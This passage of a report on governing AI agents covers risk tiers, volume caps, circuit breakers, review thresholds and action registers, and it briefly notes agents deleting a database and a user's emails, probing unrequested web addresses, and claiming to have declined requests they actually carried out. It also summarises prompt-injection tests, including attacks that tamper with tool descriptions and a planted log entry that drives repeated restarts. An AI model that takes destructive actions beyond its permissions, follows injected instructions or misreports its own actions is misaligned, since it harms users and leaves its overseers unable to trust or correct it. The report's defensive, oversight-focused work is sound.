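| Plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Most of the protection came from rules about single actions, such as who may receive an email. Total limits helped a lot on AgentDyn and less on the telecom tasks, where the thresholds from past runs stopped no further attacks. On AgentDyn, adding those thresholds also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

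The exact thresholds mattered little. Using the 80th percentile or the maximum instead of the 95th percentile changed the attack rate by less than a percentage point. One set of limits for a whole domain also worked nearly as well as a separate set for each type of task. On the telecom tasks, the attack rate was 7.5% with domain-wide limits and 6.4% with separate ones. On AgentDyn, the rates were 2.1% and 1.4%. A team could therefore start with a few rough limits and refine them later.

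Attackers who design their instructions to defeat RATION succeed more often. Two such attacks succeeded 12.0% and 15.7% of the time on the telecom tasks, mainly by tampering with tool descriptions. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced both rates to 1.2%.

RATION also helped when there was no attacker. In one test, the user asked for a web page that didn't exist. The unprotected agent responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for example by probing addresses that nobody had asked it to open, compared with 0% when RATION was used. The percentages in this test are all multiples of a twelfth, which suggests there were few runs, so the true rate with RATION may not be zero.

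### Tiers and budgets together on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs and manages programs across many servers. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, designs a set of limits for agents that diagnose and repair programs there. The tier depends on both the action and the environment:

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, such as reading logs | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
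| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| Change something directly | Automatic | Notify a person | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Denied |

All the agent's requests go through a gateway, which checks the details of each action as well as the tool. For example, an agent may change how many copies of a program are running, but may not reduce the number to zero, which would switch the program off. Kubernetes itself repeats some of these checks, so they still apply if an agent gets around the gateway with stolen credentials. Under this design, software would have blocked the PocketOS deletion even if a tired engineer had been willing to approve it. The drawback is that people have to carry out every production deletion themselves.

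The design then adds budgets for tool calls, changes in a given period, tokens and money. It also includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent and hands the problem to a person. This happens after repeated failed repairs of the same object, repeated refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. Podala Narasimha's example is an agent that keeps restarting a program that is failing because of a faulty database elsewhere. No single restart is unusual, but together they make the outage worse.

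The circuit breaker is better targeted than a plain count because it responds when the agent restarts one program three times without any improvement, a sign that it has misdiagnosed the fault. A plain count would treat this the same as restarting three different programs, which may be routine. The budgets and the circuit breaker matter most in development and staging, where the agent can restart programs without approval. In production, an engineer has to approve each restart, so these limits mainly protect against an engineer who repeatedly approves the same request.

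Podala Narasimha reports no measurements and doesn't specify how large the budgets should be, and acknowledges that no policy can determine whether a permitted action is wise. For example, an approved restart may still be the wrong repair.

### What strict combinations cost

Every added condition stops some legitimate work. If an action must pass ten independent checks and each wrongly stops 2% of legitimate actions, together they stop 18%. The retailer would have about 230 unnecessary interruptions a day.

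Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, calculate how much autonomy a strict policy leaves an agent. Their policy covers the agent's identity and permissions, where data may go, the action's reversibility and value, and who gave the instruction. It also caps the steps and spending in each task, so a fortieth order fails if the first 39 have used up the budget. They applied the policy to seven types of action at six values, once with instructions from a trusted source such as the user and once with instructions from content the agent had retrieved. Of the 84 combinations, the policy allows 7 without review, sends 42 to a person for review and denies 35.

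These figures come from the book's chosen thresholds, not from observing agents at work. They also don't quite fit the book's statement that an agent may read and draft at any value on a trusted instruction, which alone would account for 12 combinations. Either way, the policy allows only a small minority of the combinations without review.

The share of combinations is a poor guide to the workload, however, because some combinations are much more common than others. About 80% of the retailer's actions are look-ups, so if the policy allows reads, most of the agent's work goes ahead without review. But the policy requires review even for reads when the instruction comes from retrieved content. If the retailer classified customers' messages as retrieved content, employees would have to review every look-up the agent made on a customer's behalf. That choice would affect the workload far more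 than any threshold for refunds.

### Does every agent need a volume cap?

Some teams may prefer to gate actions by their consequences alone. The harm from an action depends on what it does, and usually not on how many actions came before it. No cap on the number of actions would have saved PocketOS's database. On the retailer's ordinary day, reviewing refunds and deletions covered 18 times as much of the expected loss as stopping at regular intervals. Caps also interrupt useful work, and tight caps left many tasks unfinished in Gao and Peng's coding tests.

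Supporters of this approach can argue that Yue's inbox was in the wrong tier. Deletion is destructive, so the software should have required approval from the first email. That would have worked, but Yue would have had to approve hundreds of deletions to clear her inbox. A more practical rule would let the agent delete a few emails and require approval for more. Because this rule depends on the number of deletions so far, it is a volume cap, even if the team calls it a risk tier.

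Tiers protect only against harm that somebody expected, which is the best reason to add a cap. The retailer is right to put messages in a low tier, since a wrong one costs $5, but it still loses $25,000 when the agent sends 5,000 wrong messages. Du and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for each restart, but together the restarts keep the service down. A cap would limit the damage in both cases, even if nobody had predicted the cause.

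A generous cap gives little protection against slow faults. If the retailer's agent sent 50 extra wrong messages every day, the total of 250 would stay below the cap, and the retailer would lose $1,750 a week until somebody noticed. A lower cap would catch this but would also interrupt the agent's work on busy days. Checking a small random sample of messages is a better remedy.

The examples support gating severe actions first, then adding a volume cap wherever an agent can repeat an action that changes something or reaches other people. An agent that only reads public documents has less need of a cap, apart from a limit on its running costs. A cap is also useful for the retailer's look-ups, even though the calculation gives them a loss of $0. An agent that suddenly makes 50,000 look-ups may be copying the customer database for an attacker, and a cap of a few thousand customer records a day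 would limit the leak.

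## How should product teams, engineers and subject-matter experts set the limits?

A retailer that wants to cap messages, review refunds above a threshold and require a check before account deletions has to choose a number or a rule for each. No single group of employees knows enough to set all three.

### What each group knows

Subject-matter experts can judge how much harm a wrong action does, whether anyone can repair that harm, and which professional duties apply. A pharmacist, for example, knows which food supplements are dangerous with a blood thinner. The product team knows how many customers ask about supplements, who they are, and what happens when they have to wait. Engineers know what the software can block, record and undo.

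Each group can easily set a bad limit if it works alone. The pharmacist might ask for a check on every message that mentions vitamins, without knowing that 200 of them arrive each day. A product manager might propose one refund per household, without knowing that the order system doesn't record households.

IMDA's framework gives one way to divide the work. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data they may access, and how staff escalate problems. Product teams, which in this framework include engineers, define the requirements and controls, then build, test and monitor the agent. Cybersecurity teams set basic safeguards and try to break them. Users follow the policies and report faults. The framework does not list subject-matter experts as a separate group.

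They do appear in IMDA's case study of PwC Singapore, part of the professional services network, which built a system of three agents to draft sections of internal reports. PwC divides responsibility four ways:

- The use case owner confirms that the use is appropriate and stays accountable for it, including for human oversight.
- The technology risk team advises on controls, access rights and data sources.
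- The development team, called the AI Factory, builds the system and its guardrails and manages model changes.
- End users and subject-matter specialists check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

The specialists review drafts at the end, which works because a draft has no effect until one of them approves it. If the agent can act without approval, such as by paying a refund, the specialists have to contribute earlier, when the team decides which tier the action belongs in.

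The groups will sometimes disagree. Suppose the product manager wants the agent to pay refunds of up to $500 on its own, and the finance manager wants a limit of $100. Following PwC's model, the use case owner should decide, and any dispute the owner can't settle should go to the leaders who set the permitted uses. The stricter limit should apply in the meantime, because a late refund is usually easier to fix than a wrong one. The finance manager would then have a reason to stall, so the decision needs a deadline.

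The owner can't decide every point. If the law or a professional rule requires a pharmacist's check, the owner can't waive it to save time. If the engineers report that the software can't enforce a limit, the owner has to choose a different limit or bar the agent from taking the action.

### Listing every action

Setting limits starts with a list of everything the agent can do. Rasa, which makes software for building conversational agents, calls this list an action register and publishes a guide to it. Its example is a fictional travel company whose agent handles bookings. Each row names an action, the authority and data it requires, the point where the software checks that authority, and an accountable owner.

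Rasa warns that a broad tool name such as "update_customer" can hide several permissions. At the retailer, a tool with that name might change a phone number, a delivery address, or the email address that receives password resets. A mistake in changing that email address could give a thief access to the account, so that permission needs its own row.

For each action, the domain owner asks the engineers to demonstrate one case that the software allows and one that it refuses. A refusal counts only if the system's own record shows that nothing changed, because an agent can report that it declined a request after carrying it out. The retailer's register might begin like this:

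| Action | Authority required | Where the software checks it | Owner | A case it must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Verified customer, own orders only | Order database | Support manager | Another customer's order number |
| Pay a refund | Paid order; amount within the limit or approved | Payment system | Finance manager | A second refund for the same kettle |
| Change a delivery address | Customer's confirmation of that exact address | Order system | Delivery manager | An address that changed after the confirmation |
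| Delete an account | An employee's approval | Account database | Data protection officer | An approval for a different account |

The experts supply most of the second column and the engineers most of the third. The product team can add how often each action occurs, which affects the caps and the reviewers' workload.

One refused case per action is a minimum, because an agent might refuse a direct request for another customer's order but still reveal the details when asked a series of innocent-looking questions. In another of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested whether an internal agent at the property developer City Developments Limited would reveal data to the wrong employees. Knovel combined seven user accounts with four business areas and approached the forbidden data indirectly over several messages.

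When evidence is missing, Rasa advises writing "unknown" and holding the action back. The retailer could then launch with look-ups and refunds while the engineers finish the check on address changes.

### Are expert ratings reliable enough?

Next, the experts rate the harm of an error in each row. Many organisations use a risk matrix for this, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other, and a rating such as "low" or "medium" in each cell. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known criticism of these grids, examined their mathematical properties and found that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can give the same rating to very different risks or rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and two people can reach opposite ratings of the same risk. Cox also found that a matrix can do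 worse than random choice when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

An agent's errors often have that pattern. Suppose the retailer counts an error rate above 5 in 1,000 as high and a loss above $500 as high, and rates an action "medium" if exactly one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. Messages go wrong 6 times in 1,000 and each error costs $5, so they rate "medium". Address changes go wrong 4 times in 1,000 and each error costs $400, so they rate "low". The expected loss is 3 cents per message and $1.60 per address change, 53 times as much. A team that assigned tiers from this matrix would send its reviewers the messages instead of the address changes.

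In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the criticism on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Within the "low" category, the largest risk was 1,000 times the smallest. But the matrix ranked the real infections in the right order, and the researchers found a "medium" risk smaller than a "low" one only after generating extra data points from a fitted curve. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using numerical ranges and probability distributions instead.

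Numbers help only if the experts' estimates are good. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of a method that first scores experts on calibration questions. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by their scores produced combined estimates that were more accurate and more informative than a plain average. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. However, that comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, and true tests on new questions are rarely possible.

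A simpler method is the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describe how it works. Working alone, each expert first gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. The group then discusses where and why the estimates differ, and each expert gives a second set of estimates. These are combined mathematically, so the group doesn't have to reach a consensus. This limits the influence of the most forceful person, which is useful because, as *Predicting and reasoning about replicability* notes, more confident people are no more accurate on average.

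*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) suggests that few people use structured methods because few examples show how to apply them when time and money are short. These methods can take a lot of work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts each had to make 50 estimates for one risk model alone. The process has at least two rounds and takes weeks or months.

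A retailer can avoid most of this work, because an estimate only has to be accurate enough to place an action in the right tier. Suppose a review costs $1 and catches every error, and the agent gets 1% of each kind of action wrong. Review then saves money if an error costs more than $100. If the experts' estimates for a wrong message range from $1 to $20, the retailer can leave messages unreviewed, whichever expert is right. If their estimates for a wrongly deleted account range from $500 to $8,000, it should review account deletions. The experts need a second round of estimates only for actions whose range includes $100, such as an address change with estimates from $20 to $600. This shortcut fails if every expert overlooks the same danger, so the retailer should include people who handle complaints and fraud as well as those who designed the process.

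People may also agree more about what an action does than about how bad an error would be. For Yan's study of permission rules, three people labelled 120 tools by type of action (such as reading, sending or deleting), sensitivity of the data, and whether the effects reached outsiders. Their agreement scored 0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They saw only the tools' names, descriptions and input formats, so they could all have been wrong about a misleadingly described tool. Still, the result favours sorting actions by type first and saving the experts' time for judging potential losses.

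### When does a review pay for itself?

A review pays, on average, when

error rate × loss × reviewer's catch rate > cost of the review.

The earlier examples assumed a known error rate. A new agent's error rate is unknown, so the retailer has to estimate it by reviewing the agent's work.

Suppose employees check the agent's first 600 refunds and find no errors. That doesn't mean the error rate is zero. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of 600 correct refunds in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

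(1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives 600 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/600, or 0.5%. In general, *n* checked actions without an error give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate.

If a review costs $1 and catches every error, it breaks even at $1 / 0.005 = $200 when the error rate is 0.5%, the top of the plausible range. Reviewing smaller amounts therefore costs more than it saves at any plausible error rate. The retailer doesn't yet have the evidence to stop reviewing amounts above $200.

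| Checked refunds without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Keep reviewing above | Time needed at 50 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | $20 | About 1 day |
| 300 | 1% | $100 | 6 days |
| 600 | 0.5% | $200 | 12 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | 60 days |

The line rises in proportion to the number of checks, so the retailer can loosen review in stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to relax approval requirements on the basis of demonstrated performance, and this is one way to do so. Utah takes a similar approach to prescription renewals by reviewing the early cases. A single error in 600 checks puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.8% and lowers the line considerably, to roughly $125.

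If reviewers catch only a third of errors, 600 refunds without a detected error are compatible with a true error rate of 1.5%. The $200 limit stays the same, because it depends on the errors these reviewers would catch, and the record indicates these affect no more than about 0.5% of refunds. But the expected loss on a $200 refund could be $3 instead of $1, and a perfect reviewer at the same price would be worth using for refunds above about $67. An employee who approves everything unread would also record no errors, so the retailer should plant test errors before trusting the count. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may come from fatigue.

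The calculation also assumes that small and large refunds have the same error rate. If only 15 of the 600 refunds were above $200, the retailer can conclude only that the error rate for large refunds is below about 18%. This is less of a problem while the retailer is dropping review only for small refunds, where it has most of its evidence. It would be a serious problem if the retailer used the same 600 cases to justify dropping review for refunds up to $1,000.

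The checked refunds also have to resemble future ones. Twelve quiet days in February are weak evidence about the week after Christmas, and dishonest customers may change their behaviour once they discover the limit. Finally, the loss has to equal the amount of the refund. It could be much larger if a wrong refusal drives away a loyal customer.

A model update weakens the evidence, because the 600 refunds show how the old model behaved. Strictly, the count should return to zero, but the retailer could save some work by running the new model on the same 600 requests in a test system. If it reaches the same decision in 580, employees need to check only the other 20. The test can't cover everything, because the new model may also ask customers different questions and so receive different information. A short period of full review after the switch would catch some of the problems the test misses.

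The cost test treats each error separately. Darapaneni and colleagues allow for errors that cause further errors. Let *a* be the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

If errors don't spread, *β* is zero, and the cheapest policy is to review everything when the harm, *h*, exceeds the cost of a review, *c*, and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread and *h* is below *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*), up to a maximum of 1. In the book's low-stakes example, *h* is about a third of *c*, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

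The formula assumes that reviewers are perfect and that all actions are alike, and a retailer has no easy way to measure *β*. The result is still a useful warning that the simple cost test can recommend too little review. Choosing which actions to check should work better than checking a fifth at random. Matching a complaint to the right order is a good action to check, because every later step depends on it.

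### Setting caps from logs and losses

Each cap must be high enough to leave ordinary work alone, which teams can judge from logs of normal runs, and low enough to keep losses within what the retailer could accept. Dividing the largest acceptable loss by the cost of one error gives the largest number of errors the cap may let through.

The two can conflict. If the finance manager will accept a loss of at most $500 from a messaging fault, and each wrong message costs $5, the cap would have to be 100 messages a day. That would stop the agent halfway through its usual 200.

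A shorter period can solve this. Suppose the agent has never sent more than 40 messages in an hour, according to its logs. With a cap of 50 an hour, an agent that suddenly developed a fault could send at most 50 wrong messages, a loss of $250, before it stopped for an employee to check. The product team has to warn the others about sales and product recalls, when a normal hour may be much busier. A wrong message sent only now and then could stay below the hourly cap, so a daily cap is still useful.

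If neither number can be changed, the experts and engineers can try to reduce the harm from each error. For instance, if the system waited ten minutes before sending each message, an employee could withdraw most of a faulty batch.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, sets a cumulative ceiling before every run of its payroll agent. The human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and the maximum total of the bank transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside these terms. This leaves the decision to someone who knows what the month's payroll should be. The credential needs the other terms because the ceiling alone would not stop the agent from paying the right total to the wrong people.

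### Piloting the limits

Before launch, the team should estimate whether the reviewers can keep up with the expected requests. A pilot can then test that estimate. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is a difference of 96 reviews. One possible reason is that some systems are better at flagging answers that are likely to be wrong.

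GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents in phases. From October 2025, only its own employees could use them, on non-critical systems that held less data, and without connections to outside tools. The second phase adds developers at other agencies, followed by contractors. In the first phase, GovTech found that constant approval requests strained users too much, so it allowed some commands to run without approval inside a sealed environment. It could make that change while the group was small and the systems were low-risk.

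The retailer could start by having employees approve every refund, which would also produce the 600 checked cases. It should run the caps during the pilot too, set at first to raise alerts without stopping the agent. If the message cap triggers on three ordinary afternoons, the team will know it is too low without having made any customers wait.

### Giving every decision an expiry date

A register describes what the agent may do, but people forget why they allowed it. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, security specialist Zeltser (2026) proposes a table that records that decision, with one row per workflow. Zeltser wrote it for security teams but suggests using the same columns for agents that screen CVs or pay invoices.

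The matrix has five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, "manual", people do all the work. An "advisory" AI only makes suggestions, and a "supervised" AI needs a person's approval for every action. A "conditional" AI works alone within fixed limits and passes anything unusual to an employee. People check an "independent" AI's work only afterwards. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser calls the step from supervised to conditional the biggest, because a supervised AI still has to wait for a yes every time and a conditional one does not.

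Zeltser assigns levels separately for reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, so one workflow can have several. An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes without approval but need it for each deletion. If the agent quarantines suspicious messages instead, an administrator can restore them, so it can handle routine removals on its own.

Two rows for the retailer might read:

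| Workflow | Autonomy | Accountable person | Gate | Residual risk | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Conditional up to $200; supervised above | Head of customer service | An employee approves in the payment system | Many small wrong refunds, limited by a daily ceiling | Two errors in a monthly sample; a new model; 31 March 2027 |
| Closing accounts | Conditional for locking; supervised for deletion | Data protection officer | An employee approves each deletion | A customer who doesn't notice the lock within 30 days | Any wrong deletion; a new tool; 31 March 2027 |

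The agent should return to supervised operation on the expiry date unless someone renews the row. Otherwise, it keeps its autonomy if everyone is too busy to review the row.

An acceptable agent will sometimes hit an error trigger by chance, so teams need to calculate how often that would happen. One of Zeltser's example triggers is the removal of two legitimate messages in a quarter. If the organisation accepts an average of one such error a quarter, chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of quarters. That rate is tolerable if the trigger leads to a quick review, but too high if it takes the agent out of service for a month.

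IMDA lists other events that should start a review: changes to the model or its tools, shifts in the business, worse performance and new regulation. It suggests a light process for minor changes, such as refining a prompt, and a full governance review for a new model or a change in autonomy. But even a small edit, such as deleting one sentence from a prompt, can remove an important restriction unless the software enforces that restriction separately. Engineers could rerun the register's refused cases after every change and ask for a full review if any is no longer refused.

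### How organisations set limits in practice

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners working on 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of those who answered the question, 68% said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. The interviewed teams set such limits because problems were complex, planning was unpredictable and responses had to be fast. Sixteen of the 20 also used workflows with predefined steps, and some teams gave the agent read-only access or released it to employees first.

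Two of the teams had a model score its confidence in each answer. Experts checked the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest, which is sensible because the sample can find errors in answers with high scores. Another team found that new models could break its agent's workflow, so it had to keep old models running alongside the new ones. That is a practical reason to hold a review whenever the model changes.

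The data are from April to November 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own networks. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's limits on steps may be looser.

Companies surveyed in 2026 were still cautious about letting agents act. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of retailers and every wholesale firm surveyed limit agents to looking things up. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and review higher-risk actions, while 13% run them fully autonomously. Both results can be true if many firms count look-ups as low-risk tasks. By these figures, an agent that pays refunds on its own would be unusual in retail.

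The automation company Zapier asked how firms decide what needs approval. The most common basis was regulation (66%), followed by whether the action is reversible (52%) and its dollar value (49%). These match the considerations in the procedure above, but a firm that names a criterion may not have written down a limit. Deloitte found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lack mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make alone and those that need approval.

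Some companies appear to be tightening their limits. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's August survey of organisations that use autonomous agents, 56% let agents make some changes to live systems with automated tests as the only check, or planned to within a year. In July, the figure was 75%. A fall of 19 points in one month is suspiciously large, and some of it could be due to different respondents.

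All these surveys cover what companies do or plan, and none of them shows whether firms with stricter limits have fewer accidents. Research on oversight has much the same gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most of this research is either conceptual argument or controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. A retailer therefore can't look up the right cap for its refunds and has to rely largely on its own logs, test errors and incident records.
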